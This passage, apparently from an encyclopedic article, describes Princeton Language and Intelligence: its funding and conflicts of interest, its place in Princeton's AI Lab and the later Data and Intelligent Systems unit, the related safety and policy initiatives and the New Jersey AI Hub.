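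Companies are more likely to influence which questions researchers choose than what results they report. A postdoc who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to improve the kind of model it builds and to avoid studying whether it released its last one too early. None of this means that anyone has changed a result to please a sponsor.

PLI has real protections against biased findings. It publishes its work, so others can check it, and a university cannot dismiss a tenured professor for embarrassing a donor. Having many sponsors also helps, because Google gains nothing from findings that favor Meta. These protections do less to prevent questions from being neglected, since readers cannot check a study that nobody started, and competing companies may share an interest in avoiding regulation. Tenure also does not cover the fellows, scientists and engineers on PLI's fixed-term contracts,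 who are the most likely to need a job in industry.

Endowment money keeps PLI's researchers independent of companies and the government. Rexford wants PLI to stop depending on it, which would make that independence harder to keep. The 2025 grant suspensions showed that federal agencies, like companies, can put pressure on a university. Foundation grants may be the best replacement for endowment money, although foundations also have their own priorities.

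The conflict matters little for a new proof-writing method, which anyone can test, but much more when researchers judge a particular company's model or advise officials on rules for it. The AI Lab has sought part-time policy fellows for this kind of work. AcademicJobs' *Princeton University Jobs* lists their possible tasks, which include research on safety and auditing, and advice to the heads of government agencies. An agency should ask such advisers which companies have funded or employed them, and whether they hope to work for one.

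Eight weeks after the grant suspensions, scholars from the AI Lab and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) sent the federal government a proposal to make independent testing easier. *Comments of Researchers at Princeton University* (Princeton CITP, 2025), which had twelve signatories, points out that developers largely test their own models. It suggests that the government pay for a central resource to give academics test facilities and access to those models, and that it invest heavily in computing for universities. The signatories had an interest in the proposal because they were likely to receive some of the money. Still, the testing resource would make researchers less reliant on a company's goodwill, which neither tenure nor open publication can do.

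## Where the initiative sits in Princeton's AI organisation

PLI has kept its name while Princeton has twice changed the organisation around it. In early 2024, PLI was one of four AI initiatives. That autumn it became part of the Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (the AI Lab), which became part of a larger unit, Data and Intelligent Systems (DaIS), in September 2026.

### Four initiatives in early 2024

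In March 2024, Princeton University presented PLI as one of four "nimble, high-intensity" initiatives that had significant funding from the endowment. The oldest was Princeton Precision Health, which had started in May 2022, more than a year before PLI. Its researchers combine genetic, clinical, social and environmental data to improve treatment and health policy for conditions such as kidney disease and diabetes. The other two had yet to launch. AI for Accelerating Invention would work on engineering problems such as containing the plasma in a fusion reactor, and Natural and Artificial Minds would study how research on human intelligence and research on machine intelligence can inform each other.

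Rexford preferred such temporary projects to "drawing permanent lines in the sand" because AI was changing so quickly. They still need staff, data and computers, however. Olga Troyanskaya, who directs Precision Health, said AI research depends heavily on all three and that "none of them are easy or cheap". If each of the four initiatives had set up its own support, Princeton would have paid for much of it four times.

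### The AI Lab and its start-up model

The AI Lab offered that support in one place. *Tom Griffiths named director of new interdisciplinary Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, 2024) announced that Griffiths, a professor of psychology and computer science, would direct the lab, with the computer-vision researcher Olga Russakovsky as associate director. They would head a committee of initiative leaders and representatives of existing centres. The lab held its opening event on 24 October 2024, but Princeton Engineering had already listed its three initiatives in *Initiative aims to make Princeton a leader in AI accelerated engineering*, a report on the launch of AI for Accelerating Invention that August.

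Precision Health was not among them, and neither account explains why. It was two years old by then and had a medical purpose, so it may have needed the lab less.

Liu describes each initiative as "the academic equivalent of a start-up" that could expand, merge into an existing part of the university, become self-sustaining, or be replaced by another initiative as AI changes. For PLI, becoming self-sustaining would mean finding the outside funders Rexford hoped for. If it merged, it might join the computer science department.

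The comparison with start-ups is weakest on failure, because a company closes when its money runs out, but a university initiative closes only if somebody decides to stop funding it. Liu mentions no deadline or test for that decision. All three initiatives were still running two years later and Princeton was adding two more, so the university has yet to show that it will close one.

The lab's shared staff included software engineers, data scientists, a new group of postdoctoral fellows, and administrators to handle grants and industry relations. The lab also began offering seed grants, small awards that help professors start projects. PLI had made 14 in early 2024, and the lab invited proposals for its own that October. Cummings (2026) reports in *Princeton AI Lab Awards 18 Seed Grants for Cross-Disciplinary Research* that the lab had funded another 18 projects by March 2026.

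PLI therefore gained support staff but became less separate. The lab now appoints PLI's fellows, and other initiatives use the GPUs that Princeton first advertised as PLI's. When Princeton sought a fellow for Natural and Artificial Minds, who might be a psychologist or a philosopher, it offered access to the same 300 H100s. Sharing them makes sense if PLI leaves some idle, but it increases competition for time on the cluster.

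### Data and Intelligent Systems

On 1 September 2026, Princeton University announced DaIS, which has two halves. Princeton AI continues the AI Lab, and Princeton Statistics and Data Science continues the Center for Statistics and Machine Learning. Griffiths leads DaIS with Arthur Spirling, a professor of politics. PLI continues within Princeton AI.

| Initiative | March 2024 | AI Lab, autumn 2024 | DaIS, September 2026 |
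|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton Language and Intelligence | Running | Included | Included |
| Precision Health | Running | Not included | Not listed |
| AI for Accelerating Invention | Planned | Included | Included |
| Natural and Artificial Minds | Planned | Included | Included |
| AI Alignment and Safety | – | – | Due to launch in autumn |
| Princeton Societal AI | – | – | Due to launch in autumn |

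The two halves already had close ties. The statistics centre had handled the appointments of PLI's first research scientists, and Griffiths directed the centre in early 2024, before he took charge of the AI Lab. The merger probably changed less for PLI than for the people at the statistics centre.

In July 2026, seven weeks before the official announcement, The Daily Princetonian's *New data and AI unit quietly absorbs five research units* (2026) reported that Edward Freeland, the university's survey research director, had lost his position when Princeton folded his centre into the new unit, DaIS. The five units are probably the AI Lab, the statistics centre, the Survey Research Center, an institute for computational science and a programme in data-driven social science, since the university's September article mentions all of them. Some faculty members complained that there had been little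 transparency or consultation.

Their complaint suggests a drawback of the speed Rexford wanted, since consulting the people affected takes time. The merger also came while Princeton was asking units to cut their budgets, although the university presented it as a way to speed up discovery.

DaIS looks more permanent than the initiatives inside it. It runs an undergraduate minor and a graduate certificate, and in June 2026 it was already recruiting teachers through Princeton University's *Lecturer in Data and Intelligent Systems* (2026). Students who begin a minor expect to finish it, so the university could not close DaIS as readily as a research project. Griffiths calls the structure "nimble", which fits the research initiatives because DaIS can add or drop them without changing the courses.

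### What DaIS changed for safety research

AI safety now has its own initiative. Princeton chose Elad Hazan to lead AI Alignment and Safety, and the sociologist Janet Vertesi and the historian Matt Jones to lead Princeton Societal AI. Both initiatives were due to launch in autumn 2026.

Societal AI had already begun less formally. In March 2026, *Experimenting in the Classroom, Professors Weigh Whether AI Is Friend or Foe* (Opperman, 2026) described it as a new group of researchers from the humanities, social sciences, natural sciences and engineering, including Vertesi. Students in one of Vertesi's courses asked their peers what pushed them to use AI, and the peers cited heavy workloads and career pressure. In May, the AI Lab advertised for fellows in "societal AI" to work on culture and the arts. The autumn launch would therefore give an existing group a formal place in DaIS. As of early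 December, there was no public confirmation that Hazan's initiative had started.

Princeton researchers, some of them in PLI, were working on safety well before this. *Princeton AI Alignment and Safety and Seminar* lists Chen and Hazan among the faculty organisers of a series whose topics ranged from privacy and copyright to human oversight of AI. Malladi invited people to the first online talk in March 2024 and promised recordings on PLI's YouTube channel. The first speakers included Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human preferences, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

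Engineers in AI for Accelerating Invention also work on safety. Jaime Fernández Fisac's group builds safety filters for robots, in which a learning algorithm monitors the robot and intervenes before it fails. Preventing a robot from hitting someone is quite different from preventing a chatbot from helping a criminal, so it is reasonable for more than one initiative to study safety.

Hazan's own route into the subject is mathematical. In the Future of Life Institute's *Elad Hazan*, a profile on the website of a charity concerned with extreme risks, he writes that it is "very hard to compete with a superior intelligence" but may be feasible to design mechanisms that keep one aligned. He mentions regret minimisation in games as a relevant interest. In this branch of mathematics, a player makes a choice xₜ in each round t and suffers a loss ℓₜ(xₜ). After T rounds, the player's regret is

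Σ ℓₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ ℓₜ(x),

where both sums run from round 1 to round T. The first sum is what the player actually lost, and the second is what the best single choice, repeated every time, would have lost. Good algorithms keep regret growing more slowly than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Under standard conditions this holds even if an opponent picks the losses to do as much damage as possible.

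The guarantee is attractive for alignment because it does not depend on predicting the opponent, which may be impossible if the opponent is cleverer. But the best single choice may itself be bad, and a guarantee about the average over many rounds is of little use if one round brings an irreversible disaster. Hazan's statement is only a few lines long and does not say how he would deal with either problem.

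Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended $500,000 over four years for teaching and research by two of Hazan's graduate students, Jennifer Sun and Xinyi Chen, to help them explore moving from optimisation algorithms to alignment. Hazan therefore had outside support for bringing people into alignment before Princeton gave him an initiative.

Princeton has not published a division of labour between his initiative and PLI, whose founding aims included methods to avert harm. Going by their names, Alignment and Safety could work on those methods, Societal AI could study the effects on people, and PLI could concentrate on how models work, though these subjects are hard to separate. A researcher who wants to stop a model from deceiving its users first has to find out what happens inside the model when it deceives them, which is the kind of question PLI was set up to answer.

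Nothing indicates that PLI has given up safety research. Its current profile includes safety, and its fellowship advertisement from late 2025 described PLI as focused on it. But the advertisement predates DaIS and the profile is undated, so neither is firm evidence of what PLI has done since September.

The clear advantage of a separate initiative is that Hazan can devote all its hiring to safety, whereas safety researchers applying for PLI's fellowships compete with applicants in other subjects. The risk is that PLI's model builders come to regard safety as somebody else's job. Chen and Hazan have already run a seminar together, and DaIS could reduce the risk further by giving fellows joint appointments.

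### Google DeepMind Princeton

Hazan also directs Google DeepMind Princeton, the company's laboratory in the town. The university counts the lab among its strong local collaborations, many of which Princeton faculty helped to found. Hazan saw the lab's presence as a sign of Princeton's strength, saying that "Google doesn't have labs all over the world or at every university".

Hazan's two jobs could help the new initiative. Someone who works inside a leading developer knows which safety problems arise in its models and which published methods its engineers would use, and few academics have that knowledge. His ties to Google become a problem when the initiative has to decide whether to examine the company's models, but he could leave such decisions to a colleague without those ties.

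### The policy and humanities centres

Two older centres do work that outsiders may mistake for PLI's, and Princeton did not list either among the units that DaIS took in. The Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which Narayanan directs, belongs jointly to the engineering and public policy schools. It studies how digital technologies affect society, and people in government use its research. CITP's *Artificial Intelligence* dates the centre's AI programme to October 2017, six years before PLI, and lists safety among the programme's subjects, along with privacy, fairness and economic effects.

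CITP appears to have more direct contact with governments than PLI, whose researchers mostly address other researchers. According to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025), CITP members were among the 100 experts who contributed to an international report on the risks of advanced AI, which the British government published in early 2025. *Princeton AI Dialogues*, a page from Princeton's public policy school (SPIA), lists briefings for congressional staff on AI companions in December 2025 and on jobs in April 2026, with Narayanan among the speakers at the second.

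The Center for Digital Humanities, which Martin directs, helps scholars of literature, history and languages use computers in their work. It is more than a decade old and has its own software engineers. Princeton University's *AI and the humanities* (2026) describes Paul Vierthaler's work training specialised language models on premodern Chinese texts. He wants small models that catch nuances of a particular literature, and he argues that historians can spot gaps in the training material that others would miss.

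PLI has paid for some of this work. Three of its first 14 seed grants went to projects involving postdocs at the Center for Digital Humanities, according to the centre's *CDH Postdocs Among PLI Seed Grant Awardees* (2024). One of the postdocs, Happy Buzaaba, specialised in language technology for Africa, and another project concerned literary style. The postdocs brought knowledge of texts and languages to the projects, which makes the grants a modest example of the work across disciplines that PLI promised at its launch.

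### What Princeton researchers asked of the government in 2025

In May 2025, scholars from CITP and the AI Lab sent the federal government a comment as it prepared a plan for AI research over the next three to five years. They wrote as individuals. Griffiths and Narayanan signed, but Arora, Chen and Hazan did not, so the comment is not a statement of PLI's position.

Besides the testing resource for academics, Princeton CITP's comment made three main requests. The first was to fund the spread of AI as well as its invention. The signatories pointed out that factories gained nothing in productivity for 40 years after the invention of the dynamo, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work to use electric power. To shorten the delay with AI, they proposed training for workers in every occupation, better public data, a more reliable electricity grid and carefully tested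 uses of AI in government.

They also asked for support for open models, including computing for universities. They argued that open models spread power by letting people outside a few large companies shape the technology. They also argued that open models help science, because when companies withdraw old models, nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. They wanted officials to judge the safety risks of an open model against those of closed models and of existing tools such as the internet.

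That comparison is sensible, because a model adds little danger if it only provides what a search engine would find. But it has to be redone for each generation of models, and a developer cannot recall an open model if a later comparison finds more danger. The signatories gave this difficulty little attention, although they were advising on a plan that would last for years.

Their third request was for research on how AI affects work. The studies they cited found very different effects. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-service staff by 14% overall and by 34% among the newest and least skilled. Programmers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. In Denmark, chatbots saved workers only about 3% of their time and had no effect on wages. The signatories concluded that the government should pay for long-term studies across many occupations. The case for such studies has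 grown stronger since, because the tools tested were far less capable than those of late 2026.

The comment's signatories also cited Lugha-Llama, a set of open models for African languages that Princeton researchers had recently released, to argue for more work on the thousands of languages that AI systems handle badly. Companies have less to gain from many of these languages, so this is a better example than most of research that a university can usefully do.

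### The New Jersey AI Hub

The New Jersey AI Hub is the regional and economic part of Princeton's strategy. Eisgruber and the state's governor, Phil Murphy, announced it in December 2023, less than three months after PLI's launch. *NJ, PU Announce New Collaboration for Artificial Intelligence Hub* (Levin, 2023) quotes Murphy's hope that AI companies would bring "good paying jobs" to communities across the state. According to The Daily Princetonian, the plans included research, worker training and an accelerator, which gives young companies space and advice. The hub opened in nearby West Windsor in March 2025.

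The hub's partners will judge it mainly by the companies and jobs it brings to New Jersey. PLI could produce excellent research without creating companies or jobs. A successful hub would make it easier for Princeton doctoral students to train language models only if its partners also shared their computers.
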